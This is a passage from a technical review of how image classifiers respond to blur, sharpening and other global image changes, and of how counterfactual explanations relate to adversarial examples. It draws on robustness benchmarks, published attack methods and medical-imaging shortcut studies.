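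Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences of more than 30 frames in which each frame differs only slightly from the one before. In the motion-blur sequences, ResNet-50's prediction changed between neighbouring frames about 6 per cent of the time, or nearly twice per sequence. In another test, they removed noise from the images before classifying them, and ResNet-50's overall score went from 76.7 to 82.1, where higher is worse. They suspect that the noise filter removed fine detail even where there was no noise.

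The exact percentages depend on how the experimenter prepares the images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied the same kinds of blur but did not use ImageNet-C's compressed JPEG files. Their ResNet-50 classified 50 per cent of the unfocused photographs correctly, compared with about 38 per cent on the ImageNet-C files. For zoom blur, the two results are within a percentage point.

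### Texture and fine detail

Classifiers respond to blur and edge strength partly because they rely heavily on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Many answers, from both people and networks, matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

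Very small patches of an image contain a lot of information about its class. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without their relative positions. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary network. A patch of that size can show fur or brickwork, but rarely a whole animal. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 would smear most of that detail but leave a dog's outline easy to recognise.

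The evidence suggests that a classifier that relies on shape is still vulnerable to blur. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. It chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary network. It also coped better with almost every distortion they tested, but it did worse with blur. They suggest that the paintings contain an excess of high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Shape also depends on edges, which blur softens. Training on both the repainted and original photographs, however, reduced errors for three of the four ImageNet-C blurs.

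Classifiers use some detail that people can hardly see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. For eight test pictures, a ResNet-18 correctly classified both the original and the high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. It misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. Wang and colleagues selected these eight pictures, so the examples prove that such cases exist but not that they are common.

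Another of their experiments suggests that coarse detail is important. They trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of each picture and tested them on whole pictures. With the same split as before, the low-frequency network classified 75.2 per cent correctly. The high-frequency network had learned its training pictures almost perfectly but got only 10.0 per cent right in the test, no better than guessing among ten classes. Wang and colleagues also found that an ordinary network learns coarse patterns first and finer ones later. A blurred picture therefore still contains much that the classifier can use, which may be why the heavy blur in Agarwal and Nguyen's test left so much confidence in the correct class.

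### Sensitivity at each frequency

Yin and colleagues did a similar experiment on ImageNet, but tested each network on the same kind of filtered image it had trained on. Networks classified more than 30 per cent of images correctly when the images looked like simple blobs of colour, and about 50 per cent when the images contained only high frequencies that people could not see until the contrast was increased. So photographs contain useful information in both low and high frequencies, but this experiment doesn't show which an ordinary classifier uses.

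Yin and colleagues added a wavy pattern to the test images, one frequency at a time and always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, a pattern with a typical size of about 7 per cent of the brightness range could reduce accuracy to below 30 per cent.

Blurring weakens patterns that are already in the image, so it differs from adding a pattern. The most useful results on blur come from Yin and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 to compare networks of the same design that differed in their training or in a filter applied to their input. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five strengths of each change to the images.

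| Network | Unchanged pictures | Gaussian blur | Contrast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 72.7 | 82.3 |
| Training with random noise | 93.7 | 79.1 | 57.0 |
| Training with adversarial examples | 87.3 | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| Filter that keeps low frequencies | 92.4 | 89.3 | 69.2 |
| Filter that keeps high frequencies | 93.8 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 88.4 | 95.3 |

The same blur lowers performance by 3 points for the network restricted to low frequencies and by 29 points for the one restricted to high frequencies. Whether blurring changes predictions therefore depends a great deal on the classifier. This is good evidence that a generator that succeeds by blurring has found a property of the particular network it trained against.

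The contrast column is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to remove the problem by making classifiers insensitive to blur. Training with random noise reduced the loss from blur from 24 points to 15, but the network then lost 37 points when the contrast changed. Changing the contrast is a global transformation too, so a generator might simply use that instead. AutoAugment, which trains the network on a varied mixture of altered images, did well on both. (Yin and colleagues had removed the contrast and brightness changes from the mixture, to keep the test fair.)

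Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity more directly by splitting the model's gradient with respect to the input image into frequencies. A large value at one frequency means that a small change to the image at that frequency has a large effect on the output. They find that models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

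The older figures can't be assumed to hold for current classifiers, because they come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, and a vision-language model learns from images paired with text. Either might be more or less sensitive to blur than ResNet-50. The recent learned filters of Warnecke and Rieck suggest that convolutional networks still have the weakness, but VGG-13 and ResNet-50 are old designs. Anyone explaining a newer classifier should first measure its response to blur.

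### Attacks that sharpen or blur

ImageNet-C includes no sharpening, so the evidence about stronger edges comes mainly from adversarial attacks. EdgeFool, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, amplifies detail in an image's lightness without changing its colours. It trains its network until the altered image misleads the classifier, so it appears to run a separate search for each image, unlike an explanation generator.

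Shamsabadi and colleagues compared EdgeFool with six other attacks on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class, and on 3,000 photographs of private scenes. Its very high success rate against ResNet-50 says little about edges, because most of the other attacks also succeeded against the classifier they targeted, several of them with faint noise. The images' effect on other classifiers is more informative. EdgeFool images made for ResNet-50 also misled AlexNet 52 per cent of the time. Images made for ResNet-18 by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change, misled AlexNet only 2 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 only 4. Amplified detail thus often changes the decision of a network that had no influence on how the attack amplified it, which suggests that classifiers share a sensitivity to edge strength. How much of the 52 per cent comes from sharpening alone is unclear,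 as the EdgeFool paper gives no result for the same enhancement without the adversarial term. (An attack that shifts hue and saturation at random did even better, at 71 per cent, but its colours looked unnatural.)

The changes in EdgeFool images are also coarser than noise. A standard detector smooths each image slightly and flags it if the classifier's output shifts too much. With the lightest smoothing, it flagged 99 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner images made for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only 32 per cent of the EdgeFool images.

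For blur, there is the attack of Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. Their starting point is the local weighted average behind any blur:

$$x'_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} k_{pq}\, x_q, \qquad \sum_{q \in N(p)} k_{pq} = 1$$

Here N(p) is the neighbourhood of pixel p, and the weights k are adjusted to increase the classifier's error. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but Guo and colleagues first let every pixel have its own. This version had a very high success rate, but its images looked noisy. An operation that only takes local averages can therefore produce an image that doesn't look blurred.

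To get a natural result, Guo and colleagues use a second network to find the main object and then simulate movement. The attack slides the object in one direction and the background in another, then takes a weighted average of the positions along the way. All pixels in the object share one set of weights, and the background pixels share a second set. The attack adjusts the weights and directions until the classifier makes a mistake. They report that it succeeds more often than noise-based attacks and common kinds of blur, and that it transfers better to other classifiers.

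The attack moves the object and background separately, so it is not quite a global transformation. However, Guo and colleagues also describe a version for real cameras in which both move together and the weights are all equal. This version applies a single blur to the whole picture, and the attacker chooses only how the camera moves. They tested it in a simulator and did a preliminary test with a mobile phone.

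### Why the effect depends on the class

An attack of this kind succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, but a counterfactual usually has a target class. Blurring an image moves it towards some classes and away from others.

Let s_a and s_b be the classifier's scores for the current class a and the target class b. Applying the sharpening formula S(x) = x + c(x − B(x)) with a small c changes the lead of b over a by approximately

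$$c\,\bigl(\nabla s_b(x) - \nabla s_a(x)\bigr) \cdot \bigl(x - B(x)\bigr)$$

The first bracket describes how each pixel affects the two scores, and the last bracket is the fine detail in the image. If their product is positive, sharpening (positive c) favours b, and blurring (negative c) favours a by the same amount. For any image and pair of classes, a slight blur and a slight sharpening therefore favour different classes, unless the product is zero.

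A made-up classifier with four classes shows what this means for larger changes. It measures only the amount of fine detail, D, in a photograph, and its scores are as follows.

| Class | Score | Blurred, D = 0.5 | Original, D = 1 | Sharpened, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 1 + 2D | 2.00 | **3.00** | 5.00 |
| Siamese cat | 2 + 0.5D | **2.25** | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Lynx | 2.8D | 1.40 | 2.80 | **5.60** |
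| Persian cat | 1 + D | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The classifier labels the original image a tabby. Blurring the image changes the label to Siamese cat, and sharpening it changes the label to lynx. No amount of either changes the label to Persian cat, because the tabby score is higher than the Persian cat score for every positive D. Blurring does not raise any score here. It changes the label to Siamese cat because that score falls least.

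A generator trained to turn tabbies into Siamese cats could therefore rely on blurring, and one trained for the reverse could rely on sharpening. One trained to produce Persian cats would need a different kind of change. Real classifiers measure far more than one quantity, but a Gaussian blur has only one setting, its width. As the width grows, a photograph follows a single path towards a flat patch of its average colour. Blurring can reach only the classes along that path, which are probably a small fraction of the classes in a 1,000-class classifier.

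There is some evidence that real networks have such favoured classes. For example, Warnecke and Rieck's weak filter tends to change the predicted class of photographs to "window screen", although this filter is learned and is not a plain blur. Blurring can also strengthen the evidence for an object. Wang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from 5,000 photographs and ran an object detector on them. The detector's overall score fell from 35.6 to 27.5, but it recognised some objects better than before in 1,684 of the photographs, and they could see no reason why. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over all 1,000 classes, so they can't show which classes gain from blur.

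Those averages also include changes that matter little. ImageNet has labels for 130 breeds of dog, and a blur that smears the fur may only change the predicted label from one terrier breed to another. Shamsabadi and colleagues treated such changes as failures when they trained their later filters. They sorted the 1,000 labels into 11 groups, one of them for dogs, and required the new label to come from a different group.

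If blurring a photograph changes the classifier's label from one terrier breed to another, the classifier's choice between the two breeds depended on fine detail. A change from teapot to vase under blur shows much the same thing, as do the changes in thousands of other photographs. Looking through these counterfactuals one by one therefore reveals little more than a single measurement of the classifier's accuracy on blurred images.

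## How these counterfactuals compare with adversarial examples

Someone who wants to fool a classifier and someone who wants to explain it can run the same search. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes it as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\bigl(f(x'),\, y_{\text{des}}\bigr)$$

This formula is the distance plus λ times a penalty d', which measures how far the classifier's output f(x') is from the output the searcher wants. Attackers have used searches like this since 2014, and Wachter and colleagues proposed one for explanations in 2017. An explanation generator also minimises these two quantities, averaged over many images. So we can't tell from the formula whether a blurred photograph with a changed prediction is an explanation or an attack.

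Three papers from 2020 and 2021 explain differently how counterfactual explanations relate to adversarial attacks. Each account can be applied to the two altered copies of the grinning woman's photograph that the classifier labels "not smiling", one with a closed mouth and one slightly out of focus.

### True labels and closeness

In Freiesleben's account, an image is an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong, but a counterfactual can be classified correctly. He supports this with an imaginary digit classifier that never makes a mistake. Starting from a picture of a 3, one can still find the closest picture that the classifier labels differently, such as a 9 that resembles the 3. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

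Counterfactuals and adversarial examples also differ in how close they must be to the original input x. Freiesleben calls x' an alternative to x if the classifier gives it a different class. A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x, while an adversarial example is any misclassified alternative within a distance ε that the attacker chooses. The rule for counterfactuals is stricter because needless changes mislead people. Suppose a bank's program would give a woman a loan if she earned more. An explanation that changed both her salary and her gender would make gender look like a cause, even if it had no effect. Freiesleben considers this difference less important than misclassification. An alternative that is a little too far away may still explain something, but an image the classifier gets right is useless as an attack.

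The woman in the blurred copy is still grinning, so the classifier's answer is wrong and the copy is an adversarial example for any ε large enough to include it. The copy with the closed mouth is not an adversarial example, because "not smiling" is now correct. Most people would probably sort the two copies this way, but whether the classifier is right has little to do with how much a change explains. In Delzer and Bender's experiment with watermarked faces, the counterfactual with a bolder watermark also kept its true label. It too is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition if ε is large enough, yet it showed exactly what the classifier relied on. Freiesleben allows for this overlap by suggesting that adversarial examples are a special case of misclassified counterfactuals, somewhat further from the original. He also thinks misclassified counterfactuals could help engineers find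 bugs.

Whether a blurred image counts as an adversarial example also depends on how strong the blur is. An image can be misclassified only if it has a true label, which usually comes from human experts. If the blur is so heavy that nobody can tell whether the woman is smiling, the classifier is neither right nor wrong. The image is then no longer an adversarial example, though it is no better as an explanation.

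If d is pixel distance, the closeness rule excludes both copies, so neither is a counterfactual in the strict sense. A faint pattern of noise can usually change the answer while changing the pixels much less than a closed mouth or a visible blur does. The same rule probably excludes most published counterfactual images. Both copies do fit Freiesleben's broader term, contrastive explanation, which covers any alternative that someone contrasts with the original in a way people can understand.

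He also explains why the same formula tends to produce explanations for loan applications and attacks for photographs. The space of possible images is enormous, and the training photographs fill only a tiny part of it. There are few classes, and photographs from different classes lie far apart. The closest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images. Loan data has fewer variables with simpler relations between them, and the usual distance measures favour changing only a few of them.

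### Changes that people can put into words

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same but differ in what the changed quantities mean to people. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, she understands because she knows what income is. The same calculation on a photograph returns a list of changes in pixel brightness, and people learn little from being told that one pixel should have been redder.

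Browne and Swift reach this view by rejecting two other explanations, both from Wachter and colleagues. The first is that attackers use unsuitable distance measures, which spread a tiny change over many pixels. But Su and colleagues visibly changed a single pixel, the fewest possible, and in most cases could make a network choose at least one wrong class, yet the change explained nothing. The second explanation is that adversarial images don't belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift reply that researchers have printed such images, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

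Freiesleben objects that if counterfactuals and adversarial examples differed only in the meaning of their inputs, nobody would need special attack methods for data such as loan applications. Yet researchers have developed such methods, including one that alters variables experts consider irrelevant to the decision. In his own example, an applicant deceives the bank and gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, even though everyone understands what a pet is.

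A blur is easy to describe in words: "If the photograph had been slightly out of focus, the classifier would have answered 'not smiling'." This sentence is true, and although the blur changes thousands of pixels, a single number, σ, gives its strength. By Browne and Swift's criterion, the blurred copy therefore looks more like an explanation than an attack.

But the bank's program receives income as a variable, whereas the face classifier receives only pixels. "Blur" describes the change to the picture, but the classifier may have responded to something else that the blur altered, such as the creases beside the mouth. So naming a change is not enough to explain the classifier's decision, just as Browne and Swift argue that changing few pixels is not enough.

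Their own proposal would help here if it worked. They want to explain decisions in terms of the network's internal units, for example that a picture would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. For the blurred face, the explanation might be that a unit that responds to creases had become inactive. But they acknowledge that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. Other researchers found one unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

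### When attack and explanation methods give the same result

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results of the two kinds of method are. They compared Wachter's explanation method with two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. DeepFool uses the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary is, steps towards it, and repeats this until the class changes.

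They assume that the classifier's score is approximately linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary at zero. All three methods then move the input along w, the gradient of the score, and differ only in how far they move it:

$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}} = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \delta_{\text{CW}} = c\, w, \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

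Here s is the score that Wachter's method aims for, c is a setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and λ is now the weight on distance. If s is zero and λ shrinks towards zero, Wachter's method gives the same result as DeepFool. If c equals (s − f(x))/‖w‖², it also gives the same result as Carlini-Wagner. (Pawelczyk and colleagues print a different value of λ for these cases, but it doesn't follow from their own solution.)

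With other settings the results differ. Since both changes lie along w, the ordinary distance between the Wachter and Carlini-Wagner results is

$$\left|\frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|^2} - c\right| \, \|w\|$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on this distance and on the distance between Wachter's method and DeepFool. The bounds also cover other ways of measuring distance, and they become looser when the gradient w is large.

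A third comparison is between C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and the "natural adversarial example" attack. Both search among the codes of a generative model so that their results stay close to realistic data. If they use the same model and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. The distance between their results is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances in code space at which the two searches succeed, and L is the largest factor by which the generative model can magnify the distance between two codes.

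They tested the bounds on 5,000 artificial two-dimensional points and three real datasets: Adult (income predictions for 48,842 people), COMPAS (bail decisions for 10,000 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). The classifiers for the real data were logistic regression and neural networks. All the results stayed within the bounds. On COMPAS and Adult, they also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When both the attack and the explanation method used a generative model, or neither did, their rankings had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. When only one did, the correlation fell as low as 0.63.

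None of these data sets contains images, and a linear approximation is less reliable for a change as large as a visible blur. But the theory does apply to the nine-pixel row with the bright bar. The gradient of that classifier's score is a multiple of x − B(x), the detail that a blur removes. So the first step of DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change, is a blur at 40 per cent of full strength. This lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.33, and a weaker second blur brings the score almost exactly to the threshold of 0.3.

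A photograph classifier's gradient presumably contains much besides the picture's own fine detail, so the smallest change that flips the class will rarely be a blur. A generator that blurs photographs has found a change that works on many of them, but it is usually not the smallest change that would work on each one.

### Visibility

Many recent papers distinguish attacks from explanations by what a person can see. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), the key difference is that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise instead of meaningful changes. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that standard gradient methods tend to produce such noise. They apply an attack-like method to a compressed representation of the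 image instead of its pixels.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) set a numerical threshold for visibility, ε, and explicitly depart from Freiesleben. They train classifiers on counterfactuals that they generate during training. Each search changes an input step by step, and they save the most altered version in which no single feature has changed by ε or more. They use this version as an adversarial example in training, whether or not its class has flipped. If the same search continues until the classifier is confident of the target class, its result is a counterfactual explanation. On handwritten digits, with the top and bottom rows of pixels protected from change, counterfactuals for a network trained this way needed changes about 35 per cent larger than those for an ordinary network. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network's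 vulnerability to attacks that make only small changes.

A visible blur falls outside this definition because it changes the pixels next to a strong edge by more than a small ε allows, even if most of the picture barely changes. It doesn't fit the usual description of an explanation either, because nothing in the scene has changed. The contrast between invisible noise and meaningful change therefore leaves out changes that are visible but uninformative.

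### One change for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that changes the classifier's answer for most images x when an attacker replaces x with x + v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such patterns in 2017, and Freiesleben mentions their work as one way attackers have adapted the shared formula. Some of Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks came close to learning a universal perturbation, since they added nearly the same pattern to every photograph.

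Blurring also works on every image, but the same operation changes the pixels of each image differently. A blur adds B(x) − x, which is the picture's own fine detail with the sign reversed. Someone who checks a generator by subtracting the original image from the counterfactual can easily notice a universal perturbation, because the difference is the same for every photograph. With a blur, the difference traces each person's eyes, hair and mouth, which could easily give the impression that the generator had located the features of the face.

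### Transfer and the data manifold

A change transfers if it also alters the decisions of classifiers that played no part in producing it. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further past the decision boundary transfer better. Faint Carlini-Wagner noise rarely transferred in Shamsabadi and colleagues' tests, whereas the ImageNet-C blurs harmed both AlexNet and ResNet-50, but that doesn't make a blur a good explanation of either network. A watermark that only one classifier has learned to use would transfer badly, and a counterfactual that reveals it is valuable for exactly that reason. Freiesleben makes a related point about attackers who develop their images on a substitute model. For an explanation this is risky, because the substitute may not behave like the classifier in question. (Tests on a second classifier, including the "non-adversarial rate", need to take this into account.)

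The data manifold doesn't cleanly separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples either. The blurred face could be ordinary in a collection of holiday snapshots but out of place among sharp studio portraits. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous adversarial examples are often realistic images of a kind the classifier has not seen. When C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack share a generative model, both stay near the data and produce the same results, so realism cannot separate them.

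The table applies the criteria to a face that the classifier originally labels "smiling".

| | Faint noise for one image | Universal perturbation | Whole-image blur | Closed mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to name | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| True label stays the same | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless very heavy | No |
| Works on many images | No | Yes, as the same pattern | Yes, as the same operation | No, needs redrawing for each face |
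| Affects other classifiers | Rarely, if very faint | Varies | Often | If they also use the mouth |
| On the data manifold | Probably just outside | Probably just outside | Depends on the collection | Yes |

The blur matches the closed mouth in the first two rows and the universal perturbation in the next two. It belongs with explanations if we go by visibility or Browne and Swift's criterion, but with attacks if we go by the true label.

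### Non-robust features

Calling the blur a trick assumes that the classifier was wrong to respond to it. Ilyas and colleagues challenged this assumption for adversarial examples in 2019. As Freiesleben summarises their argument, adversarial examples arise because classifiers use features in the training data that people don't. These features predict the class very well but are not robust, meaning that a small change to the image can reverse them.

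A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that in photographs of smiling people, half of the 49,152 numbers in a 128 by 128 colour image, in a fixed pattern, are on average half a brightness level too high and the other half are half a level too low. In photographs of unsmiling people it is the other way round. To measure the pattern, a classifier adds up the numbers in the first half, subtracts those in the second half and divides by 49,152. If the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the result is +0.5 or −0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.09, so the classifier is almost never wrong. Yet an attacker can reverse the result by changing every number by one level out of 256, which nobody would see. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so the real numbers would be less tidy.)

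An adversarial example shows that this classifier's answer depends on the pattern, but it fails as an explanation because nobody can see the pattern or say what it is.

The argument also applies to blur, at least in part. Yin and colleagues trained networks on high frequencies alone and showed that fine detail carries information about the class. If a classifier relied on that detail, a blur that removes it takes away real evidence, so there is some reason for the output to change. On this view, the generator hasn't fooled the classifier, though it may still mislead the viewer.

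However, a blur also smears robust features, such as the creases around a mouth, which people use too and which faint noise would leave intact. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is also disputed. Freiesleben lists three others: adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability that the training data misses, networks behave almost linearly so that many tiny changes add up, and the decision boundary is tilted and passes close to the real data. If one of these is the main cause, an adversarial direction need not correspond to anything useful in the data. Freiesleben leans towards Ilyas and colleagues, in that he doubts a better distance measure alone would get rid of adversarial examples. The images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would still rate them as close.

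### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, tried to turn adversarial examples into explanations by limiting how much the network's internal responses may change. They suspected that many attacks exploit a weakness of deep networks, in which a tiny change to the image grows from layer to layer until it overwhelms the output. Their method searches for the image x' that minimises

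$$\bigl(M(x') - T\bigr)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \bigl\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\bigr\|^2 + \lambda\, \|x' - x\|^2$$

M is the lead of the original class over its closest rival, and T is a negative target, so the first term pushes the image into another class. The last term keeps the pixels close to the original. The middle term, which is new, penalises changes in C^(l), the response of layer l, summed over a chosen set of layers. With λ' at 10,000 and λ at 1, as in the main tests on ImageNet, a change that grows as it passes through the network is penalised very heavily.

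The resulting changes are still invisible, but they fall mostly on the object rather than the background. Elliott and colleagues measure the size of the change at each pixel, usually smooth the result, and use it as a heatmap. They compare these heatmaps with those of established attribution methods. In the localisation test, a box around the strongest part of the heatmap has to overlap sufficiently with the object. The deletion test greys out the most important pixels first and records how quickly the classifier's confidence drops. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. In the pointing game, the strongest point of the heatmap has to fall on the object.

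| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game, per cent correct | 81.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

The penalty improved all four results. A variant that multiplies the heatmap by the gradient lowered the localisation error further, to 0.41. The comparison with other methods slightly favours the penalty, since Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using images that seem to overlap with the test images. Heatmaps that fall on the object also score well on localisation and the pointing game, even though the classifier may be using the background. Deletion and insertion are better evidence of faithfulness because they measure the classifier's response.

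Another check replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The heatmaps spread away from the objects and eventually almost disappeared, so they depend on what the network has learned.

These results are evidence against using visibility as the criterion, because an invisible change can still show where the classifier's evidence lies. They also suggest a way to discourage blurring. A blur alters the responses of edge-detecting layers all over the picture, including the background, while closing a mouth alters them mainly around the mouth. A penalty on changes in internal responses should therefore be larger for the blur. Elliott and colleagues did not test this, because they ran a separate search for each image instead of training a generator. A generator trained with their penalty might stop blurring but make an invisible change around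 the mouth instead. The viewer would then learn where the classifier is sensitive but not what it responds to there.

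## When a change to the whole image is a true explanation

The complaint against blurred and sharpened counterfactuals amounts to a short argument:

1. An explanation should tell the user which features drive this decision.
2. A filter that acts on the whole image alters every feature at once.
3. So a counterfactual made with such a filter doesn't tell the user which feature mattered.

ExplainGAN also argues for local changes, but neither premise of its argument is true in general. The conclusion follows from them well enough, because when many features change together and the class flips, any of them could be responsible.

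Taken literally, the second premise is false even for a blur. A moderate blur removes fine detail but hardly affects hair colour or the outline of the head. If this blur changes a decision, the classifier either relied on some fine detail or treats softness itself as evidence. That narrows the possible reasons a little, although creases, eyelashes and skin texture remain candidates.

A more serious objection is that a property of the whole image is sometimes the very feature the classifier uses.

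### Classifiers that rely on a global property

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built such a classifier on purpose. They trained a network to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the retina. To imitate scanner noise, they filtered some of the scans to remove most of one narrow band of spatial frequencies across the whole image. In the training data, the presence or absence of the filter matched the presence or absence of drusen in 95 per cent of scans.

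The score is the percentage of cases in which the network ranks a random scan with drusen above a random scan without them, so guessing gives 50. The network scored 99 on unfiltered scans, 92 when half the test scans had the filter regardless of drusen, and 74 (with a standard deviation of 15 between training runs) when the filter was applied mostly to healthy scans. The network therefore used both the drusen and the filter, and a test on clean scans would not have revealed the filter's influence. Müller and Berens made no counterfactuals, but one that added or removed the frequency band across the whole image would faithfully show part of what this network responds to, while one that only redrew the drusen would hide the network's reliance on the filter.

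Sharpness varies in ordinary medical scans too. A CT scanner computes images from X-ray measurements using a setting called the reconstruction kernel, which technicians choose. According to *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Assessment of Lung Impairment in COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a sharper kernel enhances edges and resolves more detail but adds noise. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* reports that the kernel affected how often a program recognised scans with a nodule that called for follow-up, but not how often it correctly cleared the other scans. If a hospital with a sharp kernel also treated sicker patients, a classifier trained on scans from several hospitals could learn to treat sharpness as a sign of disease.

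With tissue slides, the global property is often the hospital's staining. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides from more than 3,000 cancer patients. A network could easily identify the hospital that had sent a slide, even after standard corrections for colour. Survival and gene expression also differed between hospitals, so a network trained to predict them could do so partly by identifying the hospital. For a network that does this, a change of stain across the whole slide is a true explanation. It is perhaps incomplete, because the hospital's signature survives colour correction and so probably includes something other than the overall colour.

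The complaint is stronger for a hair-colour classifier. If the classifier measures only the brightness of the hair, brightening the whole photograph can turn its answer from brown to blond, but it also brightens the face and the wall behind, so a viewer can't tell that only the hair mattered. Lightening the hair alone would be a better counterfactual. A real hair-colour classifier may rely on other features, such as those associated with gender, because few men in CelebA are blond. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, show counterfactuals for a blond-hair classifier that add or remove makeup.

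The clearest case of an explanation generator finding a true global cue comes from skin cancer. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five programs, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanomas from harmless look-alikes. For each program and each of two image collections, the researchers trained a generator using an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration. The generator made two counterfactuals from every photograph, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, working blind, then noted how the images in each pair differed. Comparing the counterfactuals with each other guards against changes that the generator makes to every image. If its architecture softens every image, for example, both counterfactuals should be equally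 soft.

In many pairs, one image was pinker all over, and for one program the dermatologists noted a pinker background in as many as 42 per cent of pairs. To check that the tint itself mattered, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs by a fixed formula and ran the programs on them again. As in the counterfactuals, a pinker tint moved the output of one program, DeepDerm, towards benign and that of another, Scanoma, towards malignant. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, so the tint alone would probably change the classification only of photographs that were already near the threshold. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the programs learned to use the tint because of differences in how people had taken or processed the photographs. That makes it a spurious cue, and a generator restricted to local changes might well not have revealed it.

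They also found that the malignant counterfactuals often had darker background skin, which is more ambiguous because it could mean a darker skin tone, dimmer light or a different camera setting. A generator may change all of these together, and the images don't show which one affects the program. The second premise describes a real problem here, and it has consequences for patients, because a program that responds to skin tone needs a different remedy from one that responds to poor lighting.

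### One decision or the classifier in general

The first premise fits a patient who wants to know why a program called her mole malignant. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs to know how it will behave on thousands of future photographs. The patient may learn very little about her own diagnosis from the pink tint, but the hospital learns that new lamps or a different camera could change the results. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know how programs behave across many images, so the dermatologists went through thousands of counterfactuals.

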